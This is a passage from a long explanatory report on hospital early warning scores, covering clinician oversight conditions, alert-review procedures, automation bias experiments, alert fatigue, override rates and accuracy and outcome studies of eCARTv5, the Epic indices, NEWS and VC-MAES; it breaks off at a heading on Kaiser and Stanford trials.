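Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argued in 2026 that involving a clinician is not enough for meaningful oversight. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists their four conditions: clinicians must understand the system, have time to weigh its output, have the authority to dispute it, and be able to step in when it is wrong. Yu's *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* (2026) uses the term "cognitive space" instead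 of "time". This is a stricter condition, because a nurse who is interrupted four times in ten free minutes has time but little chance to think.

A hospital can turn each condition into an arrangement that an inspector could check on a ward.

| Condition | Arrangement on the ward | How to inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The alert shows which readings raised the score and how old they are; staff know which patients the score does not suit | Ask night nurses what the score leaves out and what a blank score means |
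| Time | A named colleague covers the nurse's other patients during a review | Compare alert times with bedside examination times on the busiest shifts |
| Authority | Any nurse may call the rapid response team, or refuse an action that an alert prompted, without a senior's permission | Look for calls made despite a low score or a senior's objection, and ask what happened to the caller |
| Ability to intervene | Working equipment, a team that comes when called, and a way to switch off a faulty score | Make an unannounced test call at 3:00 and time the team's arrival |

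*Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, which examined discharge paperwork for newborns, found that responsibility, the ability to verify and authority could lie with different people. Someone who recognised and reported a problem did not necessarily control the decision.

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case in a Nevada emergency department. A sepsis alert appeared for an elderly woman with very low blood pressure, and the charge nurse told a colleague, Adam Hart, to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone and warned that her kidneys could not clear the extra fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but Hart refused. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

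Hart had the relevant knowledge but not the authority to settle the question, so resolving it depended on a doctor being within earshot. This is Hart's account, and the hospital would not comment, so it is not known whether the fluids would have harmed her.

### From the alert to the bedside

An alert must be linked to a specific action. *From Algorithm to Bedside* advises clinicians that "predicts deterioration" is too vague a purpose for a tool, and that the tool should be tied to an action such as a bedside reassessment or a transfer. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* says institutions should specify who reviews, when, with what information, with what power to override, and how they record the review.

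The procedure below does this for alerts from the example hospital's machine-learned score. Its time limits are invented. A NEWS2 total of 7 still triggers its own immediate emergency response.

1. The alert goes to the patient's own nurse by name, with the readings behind it.
2. Within 15 minutes, the nurse examines the patient and records whether they look better, the same or worse.
3. The nurse counts breaths for a full minute, checks the level of consciousness, repositions the oximeter probe, and then repeats the other vital signs.
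4. The nurse calls a doctor or the rapid response team if the new NEWS2 total reaches its usual limits or if the patient looks worse. Otherwise the nurse takes another full set within an hour.
5. The nurse records the new readings, the action and, if there was none, the reason. The software records the times.
6. If nobody has recorded a bedside examination after 15 minutes, the software notifies the nurse in charge. After 30 minutes it calls the rapid response team.

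Breathing rate comes first because it is the reading that staff are most likely to have entered without measuring it. Tapping "accept" on a phone does not stop the timer in the last step. If 5% of alerts went unanswered and nobody followed up, the hospital would miss about 30 alerts a month, six of which would be correct.

The nurse makes a judgement before the new readings so that it is as independent as possible. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends such an independent first assessment, along with a pause whenever the software's output conflicts with the patient's condition. Here the judgement is only partly independent, because the nurse already knows from the alert that the score is high.

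Routine rounds are a better time to record the nurse's judgment. The nurse could tap "worried" or "not worried" before the screen shows the score. This would also cover patients who never trigger an alert. With 333 patients, six rounds a day and five seconds a tap, it would take the hospital's nurses a combined total of nearly three hours a day.

However, committing to a judgement can make clinicians less willing to change it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, found that they were reluctant to accept AI suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the AI was right. A nurse who has tapped "not worried" may likewise resist a correct alert. The hospital can reduce this risk by letting the recorded judgement strengthen the response to an alert but never cancel it, so that even a nurse who isn't worried repeats the vital signs.

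*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) considers what physicians should do when a system's recommendation differs from their own. An early warning score doesn't recommend treatments, so the disagreement is usually about whether a patient needs more attention. Extra attention rarely harms the patient, so if either the clinician or the score indicates a need for it, the patient should receive it until a senior clinician has examined them in person, say within 30 minutes. The same rule would be dangerous for treatment. In Hart's case, giving fluids looked like the more active response but might have been more harmful. An alert should therefore prompt an examination, and only a clinician who has seen the patient should start a drug or fluids.

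Recording disagreement should take no more effort than recording agreement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions on an annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as AI output when correcting them took extra work. If "alert appropriate" takes one tap and "alert wrong" opens a page of questions, the hospital will collect many false agreements.

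### Who should look first

The **bedside nurse** can gather evidence the software lacks by counting breaths, checking the patient's colour and asking how they feel. A ward gets about 1.5 alerts a day, so the workload is manageable on average. But the nurse may have entered the wrong breathing rate and would then be checking their own work, which is another reason to require new measurements.

A **remote nurse** sees the whole hospital at once. At St. Luke's, the nurse watches three screens showing every patient's status, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A remote nurse can put the most urgent alerts first and notice when a ward has stopped sending data. Reviewing the example hospital's 20 daily alerts would take about an hour, at three minutes each. However, the remote nurse reads mostly the same numbers as the software, so the same errors will often mislead the nurse too.

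Remote review can also burden the ward, and it saves no visits when bedside staff must evaluate every alert. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) opens with a fictional nurse, based on the experiences of real nurses, who is checking one patient when a virtual nurse sends her to another at risk of falling. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that policy there requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team, which takes nurses away from patients they already know are at high risk.

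The **rapid response team** has skill and authority, and its members have not already formed a view of the patient. The Inquirer describes a St. Luke's nurse who had just noticed a fast heart rate when a critical care doctor arrived in response to an alert about falling oxygen. But a team's time is limited. If the example hospital's team spent 20 minutes on each alert, including the walk, 20 alerts a day would take nearly seven hours. About 28% of alerts would arrive while the team was with another patient, and four in five visits would be to patients who were not about to deteriorate.

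Some hospitals do send alerts straight to the rapid response team. One such system increased the number of rapid response calls in a study by Nahass and colleagues, summarised in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026). The next section covers effects on deaths.

In the example hospital, the bedside nurse is the best first reviewer for most alerts, but the rapid response team should go directly to patients with the highest scores. A remote nurse would be most useful for following up on unanswered alerts, and should not dismiss an alert based only on what the screen shows.

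### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

These arrangements all assume that a reviewer will notice when the software is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. As in the abstention trial described earlier, each participant read written cases of acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged the likelihood of each of three possible causes.

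The clinicians diagnosed two cases unaided and six with a model's predictions. In three of the six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. About half the clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction. The table shows the change in percentage points from the unaided accuracy of 73.0%.

| | No explanation | With explanation |
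|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The harm from the biased model was about four times as large as the benefit from the standard model. If a system behaved like the biased model in one case in five and like the standard model in the rest, the harm and benefit would roughly cancel out.

Explanations did little to reduce the harm. The improvement of 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2) could be due to chance. According to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the highlighted areas showed the model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. These clues were often obvious. In one case, the model marked areas outside the lungs of a patient without pneumonia, and some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

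A screen that lists the reasons for a score can still hide a bad reading. For example, "Breathing rate 18: normal" correctly explains a low score, but a clinician can't tell from it that nobody counted the patient's breaths. Showing the age and source of the reading would be more useful.

The later abstention trial by Jabbour and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy from wrong predictions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Dratsch and colleagues that found larger effects among 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

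*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) describes a pilot in which 59 nurses and nine physicians each judged 21 recommendations, 11 of them deliberately wrong. Participants learned after each answer whether the advice had been correct, but they still accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones. They reported less trust in the wrong advice, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but often accepted it anyway. The participants came from a paid online panel, and the researchers did not check their professional credentials.

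*Stuck on Suggestions* reports milder results. AI advice improved the pathologists' performance overall, and automation bias in its purest form occurred in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make this bias more frequent, but it may have made the resulting errors worse.

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers a possible reason for the spread. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine recruited paid online workers for tasks in which the workers had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did realistic tasks. This is a fair criticism of the older literature, but it does not discredit the 2023 trial, in which practising clinicians diagnosed a condition they commonly treat.

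### From written cases to the ward

Clinicians reading a written case cannot count the patient's breaths or ask a relative whether the patient seems confused, so they lose the main advantage of bedside review. Participants also knew that a careless answer would not harm a patient. The experiments may therefore overstate how often a nurse at the bedside would follow a wrong score.

Participants in the experiments, however, had the case in front of them and a single task to do, whereas a ward nurse is interrupted, works through the night and sees the same system for months. The experiments also tested advice about a diagnosis or an image, which is more specific than a warning that a patient may be getting worse.

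The biggest difference is what staff learn from experience. At the example hospital, four in five alerts are wrong, while 99% of patient-days without an alert are uneventful, so nurses learn to doubt alerts and to trust their absence. Both habits are reasonable on average, but doubting alerts slows the response to the 120 correct ones, and trusting their absence makes nurses less suspicious about the 80 missed patients. The experiments mostly measured whether people accept a wrong positive suggestion, which is only part of this problem. For evidence that users overlook problems a system fails to flag, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on research in aviation and task monitoring.

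The evidence supports planning for automation bias, but not copying the figures of 11 percentage points or 7% into a hazard log. *From model failure to system harm* recommends testing how an organisation's own users respond to incorrect advice and to withheld recommendations. A hospital could put 20 nurses through one simulated case each, with an actor as the patient and a falsely low score on the screen. If five followed the score, the estimate would be 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 49%. A test of this size could reveal a serious problem but would be too imprecise to compare two screen designs.

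### Alerts that nurses stop trusting

In 2023, UC Davis Health's bone marrow transplant unit began using the BioButton, a small sensor worn on the chest that continuously tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there and a union representative, told Scientific American that the alerts reported changes in vital signs without specifics and often led to no useful finding. She already kept a mental list of patients to watch, and the device added a second list that she could not interpret.

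Before the rollout, nurses had asked how the sensor would work on different body types and how quickly they should respond to its alerts. Beebe says managers had few clear answers. Managers told nurses the sensor could help detect bleeding strokes early, but Beebe considered changes in heart rate, temperature and breathing to be late signs. Slurred speech, poor balance or difficulty waking the patient would come earlier, and the sensor measured none of them.

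The hospital stopped using the device after about a year. Beebe says nurses were noticing the sickest patients much faster than it did. UC Davis Health says only that the alerts offered no clear advantage over its existing monitors. Neither account includes figures, so they don't establish how accurate the sensor was. But the hospital had asked staff to review alerts before telling them what an alert meant or how fast to act on it.

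Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond to alerts more slowly or less often after many unhelpful ones. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, ten studies described over-reliance or related biases, while others reported that users had little trust in the system and dismissed its alerts. In some of these, trust fell sharply after users saw errors, even though the system was performing as well as expected.

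Mitchell estimates that about half of the central team's alerts at his hospital are false, and he says his colleagues have trouble trusting them. This is one nurse's impression, and Kaiser Permanente says it rigorously tests and continuously monitors its tools. Half would be low compared with published results for early warning scores, possibly because nurses count an alert as useful whenever the patient needed something, even if no deterioration followed. His account also suggests that staff can lose trust in alerts that are far more accurate than the example hospital's.

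Alert fatigue can cancel the benefit of a more sensitive threshold. Suppose nurses respond properly to 90% of alerts at the current threshold, so they help 108 of the 120 patients it correctly flags. The lower threshold correctly flags 150 patients, but if the extra alerts reduced proper responses to 70%, nurses would help only 105.

### What an override rate can't show

Hospitals often track the override rate, the share of alerts on which a clinician decides to take no further action. They cannot safely infer fatigue from a high rate, or that staff follow the software blindly from a low one, as three invented sets of reviewers at the example hospital show.

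| Reviewers | Override rate | False alerts overridden (of 490) | Correct alerts overridden (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge every alert correctly | 80% | 490 | 0 |
| Dismiss alerts at random | 80% | 394 | 96 |
| Accept almost every alert | 5% | 24 | 6 |

Reviewers who judge every alert correctly have the same override rate as those who dismiss alerts without looking, but the careless reviewers wrongly dismiss alerts for 96 patients. Reviewers who accept almost every alert miss few correct ones but act on 466 false ones, which may lead to unnecessary tests and treatment.

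The rejection rate also changes with the software's accuracy, even if reviewers behave the same way. Participants in the pilot by Choudhury and colleagues rejected 34% of all recommendations. If 90% of the recommendations had been correct, and participants had rejected correct and wrong ones at the same rates as before, they would have rejected 20% overall. A manager could mistake that drop for reviewers becoming complacent.

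The hospital should measure overrides of correct and false alerts separately. Outcomes alone don't show which alerts were correct, because timely treatment may prevent a deterioration and make a correct alert look false. A senior clinician can read a random sample of records up to the time of the alert, without seeing the score or what happened next, and judge whether the patient needed help. Reviewing 50 records a month at 15 minutes each would take 12.5 hours. The same clinician should also review deteriorations that triggered no alert and note whether anyone had called for help, since override rates don't include those patients.

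### How much to rely on clinicians' vigilance

Many critics consider clinician review too weak to be a main safeguard. *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) argues that human watchfulness is unreliable and needs support from better design. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) says that relying on review moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors who are already at the limits of their time and attention. It describes a doctor who believes a thyroid nodule is benign when an AI tool has flagged it as suspicious. To override the tool, the doctor must document and justify the decision, and accept liability if the tool turns out to be right. Going along with the tool is easier, even when it leads to an unnecessary biopsy.

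Some errors are also invisible to any single reviewer. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026) calls human oversight symbolic reassurance and argues that a lone reviewer will not detect harms concentrated in particular groups. A nurse with one 85-year-old patient cannot see that the score underestimates risk in patients over 80. To find that out, someone must tally hundreds of cases. The law professor W. Nicholson Price II wants policymakers to rely less on individual clinicians to check each recommendation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026).

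The most extreme version of this view is that AI performs worse when people step in to correct its errors. Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, quoted in Medical Economics, consider this likely. One of the co-authors, Vinod Khosla, is a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies. Their argument concerns language models that diagnose patients and choose tests, and it does not apply well to a score that misses 40% of deteriorations and uses only what is in the record.

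Defenders of bedside judgement point to information that the record leaves out. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies medical algorithms at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that models will never have all the information a clinician has, such as how patients answer questions and how they walk. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, advises believing the nurse when a nurse and a doctor disagree about a tool. The evidence for this side is mostly stories in which the nurse turned out to be right, and people rarely tell stories about hunches that came to nothing. Gleason's finding on hidden low oxygen is stronger evidence because it compares nurses' concerns about patients with and without the problem.

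The two sides mostly describe different tasks. The experiments show that clinicians are unreliable when they check a machine's conclusion against the same information the machine used, while Obermeyer's point concerns clinicians who bring new information. A nurse who counts breaths, or calls for help about a patient with a score of 2, detects illness independently of the software. Hospitals should protect that work even if the scoring software improves, and should not count a doctor's approval of an on-screen score as an equal safeguard.

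## Testing accuracy and effect on patients

Before an early warning score starts alerting staff, a hospital needs to know how often the score is right about the hospital's own patients, and whether those patients do better when staff respond. An accurate score can still help nobody if it flags only patients whom a nurse has already found or whom no treatment can save.

A hospital can answer these questions with five tests, listed in order of increasing cost and risk. The stopping limits below are invented for the example hospital, and a real hospital should write down its own before each test.

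| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past records from other hospitals | Whether the score ranks patients it was not trained on | Whether it suits this hospital's patients and data | The vendor has no such results, or the score does no better than NEWS2 at the same number of alerts |
| The hospital's own past records | Sensitivity, positive predictive value and alert numbers here, overall and by patient group | How the score copes with late or uncorrected data | It finds no more deteriorations than NEWS2 for the same number of alerts, or sensitivity in one group is 10 points below the rest |
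| Silent running | Accuracy on live data, and how many alerts come before staff act | What staff would do with the alerts | Live sensitivity is 5 points below a later recalculation for the same patients, or most correct alerts come after treatment has begun |
| Limited live use on a few wards | Whether staff answer in time, and what other work suffers | Any effect on deaths, because there are too few | One alert in ten has no bedside examination within 30 minutes, or staff make fewer calls for help without an alert |
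| Controlled study | Whether patients do better | Which part of the programme helped | Patients come to more harm with alerts, or the benefit at the planned end does not justify the staff time |

If the developer fixes a score that failed, the hospital should repeat the test on new data, because a fix fitted to the old data will look good on that data.

### Six scores on the same patients

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on the same 362,926 hospital stays at seven campuses of the Yale New Haven system. Three were commercial AI scores (eCARTv5, the Epic Deterioration Index and the Rothman Index), and three were points tables (NEWS, NEWS2 and the older Modified Early Warning Score, or MEWS). Deterioration meant death on a ward or transfer from a ward to intensive care within 24 hours of a score.

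The researchers matched the thresholds to compare the scores fairly. Each score's high threshold had about the same specificity as NEWS at 7, and each moderate threshold had about the same sensitivity as NEWS at 5, except that the moderate MEWS threshold was less sensitive.

| Score | Kind | Area under the curve | Positive predictive value, moderate threshold | Positive predictive value, high threshold | Sensitivity, high threshold | Median lead time, high threshold |
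|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 | AI | 0.895 | 17.3% | 23.3% | 42.5% | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | Points table | 0.831 | 8.7% | 15.8% | 30.5% | 6 hours |
| NEWS | Points table | 0.829 | 9.5% | 19.1% | 31.5% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | AI | 0.828 | 6.9% | 16.6% | 27.9% | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | AI | 0.808 | 6.3% | 14.5% | 24.2% | 1 hour |
| MEWS | Points table | 0.757 | 8.2% | 16.9% | 27.6% | 5 hours |

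NEWS, which a nurse can calculate on paper, gave more precise alerts than two of the three AI scores. NEWS and the Rothman Index had about the same area under the curve, so a hospital that compared only that measure would have missed the difference in precision. eCARTv5 was clearly the best. At the high threshold, it flagged 1,473 more of the 16,693 stays with a deterioration than NEWS did, while alerting on 4,809 fewer stays overall.

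The researchers gave a lead time of zero to any deterioration that a score never flagged. The Rothman Index flagged 47.5% of the stays with a deterioration at its high threshold, so its median lead time had to be zero. The Epic index flagged 53.7%, and its median of one hour also reflects missed deteriorations as much as late alerts. At the moderate thresholds, median lead times ranged from 20 to 31 hours, but an alert that came more than a day before a deterioration may have had a different cause.

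Several of the researchers had also developed eCARTv5, and one of the listed affiliations is AgileMD, the company behind it. The comparison was also slightly unequal because staff could see the Epic and Rothman scores at the time, whereas the researchers calculated the others afterwards. If a visible score prompted treatment that prevented a deterioration, the study counted that score as a false alarm. Results were similar at campuses with and without phone alerts, which suggests this effect was small.

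Not all earlier studies support this ranking. The Epic index appeared to do better than NEWS in two of the three that Edelson and colleagues cite. One of those two studies counted a call to the rapid response team as a deterioration, which could favour a score that staff saw before deciding to call.

FDA clearance did not guarantee better performance than a free points table. The Rothman Index was one of only two general early warning scores the agency had cleared when the comparison was published. A campus also could not rely on another campus's figures, even within the same health system. The Epic index had an area under the curve of 0.856 at one campus and 0.727 at the campus with the oldest patients.

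### eCARTv5 beyond Yale

Churpek and colleagues tested eCARTv5 on 1,769,461 past admissions at 21 hospitals in four states, none of which had supplied training data. Its area under the curve was 0.834, compared with 0.766 for NEWS. At the high thresholds, eCARTv5 had a sensitivity of 38.6%, compared with 28.0% for NEWS. At those thresholds, 14.2% of eCARTv5's alerts were correct, compared with 9.9% for NEWS.

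The area under the curve is lower than the 0.895 at Yale, probably because this study counted all 133 million scores, while the Yale comparison drew one score at random from each stay. The two studies are not fully independent, since both cover hospitals in Connecticut and may share patients.

According to the text of the published results, the new version of eCART did best in every hospital, but the table shows the previous version slightly ahead in the largest of the three health systems (0.812 against 0.807). That health system also had more missing data on breathing-rate trends, which may have lowered the new version's score. A hospital with incomplete breathing-rate data should expect results closer to the bottom of a developer's reported range than to the average.

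### How much machine learning adds

A Danish preprint, *Complex models, marginal benefits*, was less favourable to machine learning. It compared how well NEWS and a gradient-boosted model predicted death within 24 hours, using more than 2 million admissions to 15 hospitals. The model also used laboratory results, age, sex and medical history. The area under the curve was 0.902 for NEWS and 0.932 for the model. The model's gain in net benefit, which offsets correct alerts against false ones, was at most 1.8 correct identifications per 10,000 patients.

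*AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, which covers 2,080,765 admissions, and gives the overall gain as 1.9 per 10,000. The gain was 0.9 per 10,000 (about one extra patient in 11,000) among patients with a NEWS of 0 to 4, and 78.1 per 10,000 (about one in 128) among those with a NEWS of 7 or more.

Yesil concludes that hospitals should reserve complex models for patients who are already unstable. But a NEWS of 7 already calls for an emergency assessment, so a better model could help a stretched team decide whom to see first but would rarely identify a patient nobody was worried about. Patients whose illness is hidden are mostly in the low group, where the model added almost nothing.

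The choice of outcome may explain much of the difference from the Yale results. NEWS already predicts imminent death well, so there is little room for improvement. *Prospective external validation of a deep-learning-based early-warning system for major adverse events*, by Sim, Cho and colleagues, reports results by outcome for the 6,039 Korean hospital stays described earlier. For death, NEWS had an area of 0.937 and the commercial score, VC-MAES, had 0.994. For unplanned transfer to intensive care, NEWS had 0.698 and VC-MAES had 0.890.

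Most of the deteriorations at Yale were transfers, so eCARTv5 had more room to improve on NEWS there. Some of that improvement may come from detecting illness earlier, and some from better predicting what doctors are about to do. Whether it helps patients depends on how much comes from each.

### Scores that follow the doctor

Suppose a nurse becomes worried about a patient at 14:00, and at 14:20 a doctor orders more oxygen and a lactate test. At 15:00 the lactate result enters the record and pushes the score over the alert threshold. At 18:00 the patient moves to intensive care. An accuracy study would count this as a correct alert with three hours' lead time, even though the staff had already recognised the problem before the alert.

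The effect can be large because clinicians order some of the tests used as inputs, such as lactate, mostly when they are already concerned. Increasing oxygen treatment is also a clinical decision, and eCARTv5 weights it heavily.

The example hospital's system flags 120 of 200 deteriorations a month. If treatment began before the first alert in 50 of those 120 cases, the alerts could have made a difference in only 70. Sensitivity would still be 60%, but the system would have alerted staff before treatment began in only 35% of deteriorations.

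A hospital can measure this by stopping the clock at the first sign of suspicion:

1. For each patient who deteriorated, find the earliest order that shows concern, such as antibiotics, a lactate test, extra oxygen or a call to the rapid response team.
2. Discard every score after that time.
3. Count the patients whom the remaining scores flagged.
4. Measure lead time to that first order instead of to the transfer.

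This method is strict, because a doctor may order a routine test without much concern, and an alert can still add urgency after treatment has started. Reporting results both ways gives a range. Edelson and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the scores found deteriorations that clinicians had missed, so even eCARTv5's 11 hours may overstate the useful warning time.

Treatment can also make a score look worse than it is, because a correct alert counts as false if staff treat the patient in time. The Danish researchers tried to correct for this with propensity score weighting. This method generally estimates each patient's chance of getting a treatment from their recorded condition, then gives more weight to untreated patients who resemble treated ones. It cannot correct for anything the record leaves out, such as how ill the patient looked.

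### The Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model shows why a hospital should not rely on a developer's own accuracy figures. It predicts sepsis rather than deterioration in general, and many hospitals had it because it came with their record system. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports a meta-analysis by Northwell Health researchers of 22 external studies covering 2.3 million patients. The sepsis model had an average area under the curve of 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. The Epic Deterioration Index scored higher, at 0.79.

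Epic replied that most of the studies tested its first-generation models. It said that hospitals can fit its current sepsis model to their own patients, and that researchers had validated this version independently in four health systems. Poor results for the old model are still a good reason to test the new one locally, but they are not evidence against it.

A 2026 preprint, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, evaluated an Epic sepsis model in live use at one health system. The researchers trained statistical models on 86,884 hospital stays from before staff could see the score, then used them to estimate what would have happened in 14,254 later stays without the score. They expected 1.82% of the later patients to die in hospital, and 1.21% did. Antibiotic use was also lower than expected, at 43.5% against 47.0%, which is evidence against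 the concern that sepsis alerts lead to needless antibiotics.

A one-third drop in deaths among all inpatients, with or without sepsis, is surprisingly large for a sepsis alert. The live period lasted only four months, from late August to December, and anything else that reduced deaths in that time would look like an effect of the software. Sepsis was also less common in those months, so the patients may have been healthier to begin with.

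### Patient groups that need separate results

Sim and colleagues' results show that a score can work well on average but badly for one group of patients, and that mixing very different patients can raise the average.

| Patients | Stays with a deterioration | VC-MAES, area under the curve | NEWS, area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 217 of 6,039 | 0.918 | 0.797 |
| Internal medicine | 207 of 2,177 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
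| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 10 of 3,862 | 0.964 | 0.928 |

Nearly all the deteriorations were in internal medicine, where the score's area under the curve was 0.852. The overall figure of 0.918 is higher partly because it includes comparisons that staff could make without software, such as ranking a 78-year-old medical patient as higher risk than a healthy woman on the maternity ward. The 0.964 for obstetrics and gynaecology is based on only ten deteriorations.

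Excluding patients with do-not-resuscitate orders changed the results even more. For VC-MAES, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.918 to 0.862, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which roughly averages positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity, fell from 0.352 to 0.032. Much of the score's apparent success probably came from predicting deaths that staff already expected. Hospitals should report results both with and without these patients, because an alert can still help some of them, though seldom by preventing a death.

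The example hospital also needs separate results for three age groups (under 65, 65 to 80, and over 80), for patients with chronic lung disease, for each type of ward, and for nights and weekends. If it admits pregnant women to wards that use the score, it needs separate results for them too.

The effect of skin tone is harder to test. eCARTv5 had almost the same area under the curve for Black patients (0.831) as for white patients (0.833), which is reassuring about its overall ranking but does not rule out harm from oximeter bias. If a falsely high oxygen reading keeps a patient out of intensive care and the patient survives, the case counts as uneventful in the study and the low score as correct. Finding such patients requires blood gas results and, ideally, measured skin tone.

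About 92 deteriorations are enough to measure a sensitivity of 60% to within 10 percentage points. A group that accounts for a tenth of the example hospital's deteriorations would supply that many in under five months. For a smaller group, the hospital should pool its counts with those of other hospitals that use the same score. It should not treat a result from ten patients as evidence that the score is safe for that group.

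### Silent running and limited live use

Stored records are tidier than live data because staff have had time to correct mistakes and enter late readings. Churpek and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy by running eCARTv5 live on 205,946 further admissions. The area under the curve was 0.828, close to the 0.834 from past records.

For 162,335 of these admissions, the researchers also recalculated the scores afterwards. The live system had produced 12% more scores, with an average of 53 instead of 49, and its area under the curve was slightly lower (0.817 against 0.825). They suggest that this was because staff had corrected some readings and backdated others. The ranking of patients hardly changed, but a higher average score could put more of them over a fixed threshold. A hospital that set its threshold from past records should therefore recount its alerts during silent running.

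NEWS2 and the usual calls for help must continue during this test, so that no patient depends on a score that staff cannot see. Silent running is also the best time to measure how many alerts would have come before staff acted, because the alerts cannot yet influence what staff do.

Hospitals then test the response to alerts through limited live use. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, began with its flagship hospital. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a committee checked how often the Epic index sent alerts and whether they concerned the right patients, then adjusted it because it was too sensitive. The committee set three alert levels, with a red alert at 60 or above, and decided to notify the rapid response team instead of the bedside nurse or the attending doctor.

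If the example hospital tried its score on two of its 14 wards, it would see about 87 alerts and 29 deteriorations a month. That is enough to learn whether nurses reach the bedside in time and whether other patients' observations are delayed. It is far too few to show an effect on deaths, so good early results from one ward should not decide whether the hospital adopts the score.

Changes in treatment are easier to detect. *Deep Learning–Based Early Warning Systems in Hospitalized Patients* (2025) describes a Korean hospital that introduced VitalCare, the commercial system containing VC-MAES. Before staff used the system, 3.9% of ward patients had a new oxygen order within two hours of the first moderate alarm, compared with 9.4% in the same season a year later. Staff evidently responded to the alarms, but more oxygen orders do not by themselves mean better care.

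### Fewer deaths in New Jersey

RWJBarnabas extended its system to 11 hospitals, and the results appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2026. RWJBarnabas Health's statement on the study (2026) covers 23,132 patients who reached the high-risk category. In-hospital deaths among them fell from 23.1% before the change to 18.6% after it. After the researchers adjusted for differences in patients' risk, the odds of death were 18% lower (odds ratio 0.82). The share of stays with a call to the rapid response team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

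The unadjusted death rates give an odds ratio of 0.76, so the adjustment removed about a quarter of the apparent effect. The later patients were somewhat less ill by the measures in the record. The adjusted odds ratio of 0.82 corresponds to a fall in the death rate from the earlier 23.1% to roughly 19.8%, or one fewer death for every 30 high-risk patients.

A before-and-after design can't rule out other causes of the improvement in care, such as better staffing. The group was also completing its move to Epic's electronic record system, and a new record system can also affect care. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the group planned to finish the move in October 2024.

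The group of high-risk patients may have changed. Suppose 1,000 patients crossed the threshold before the change and 231 died. If staff then took observations more often, the software might flag patients with brief or mild abnormalities whom it would previously have missed. Adding 242 such patients, all of whom survive, would lower the death rate from 23.1% to 18.6% with the same number of deaths. Risk adjustment should remove much of this effect, but only to the extent that the recorded data show how ill each patient was.

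In-hospital death is also an imperfect outcome. A visit from the rapid response team can lead to a conversation about the patient's wishes and a move to a hospice, so the patient dies there instead of in hospital. Counting all deaths within 30 days avoids this problem.

Whether the fall in deaths at the Korean hospital was statistically significant depends on the comparison period. During the silent period, which was one winter, there were 19.7 deaths per 1,000 admissions. The rate over the following 14 months was 15.9, a significant fall (P = 0.02). But more patients die in winter, and the fall to 16.8 the next winter was not significant (P = 0.12). Unplanned transfers to intensive care fell significantly between the two winters (P = 0.03), but the researchers used a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement. A two-sided test on the same figures gives a P value of about 0.06. Some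 of the researchers worked for the vendor. The hospital also had no rapid response team beforehand, so hospitals that already have one may have less to gain.

### Kaiser, Stanford and the randomised trials

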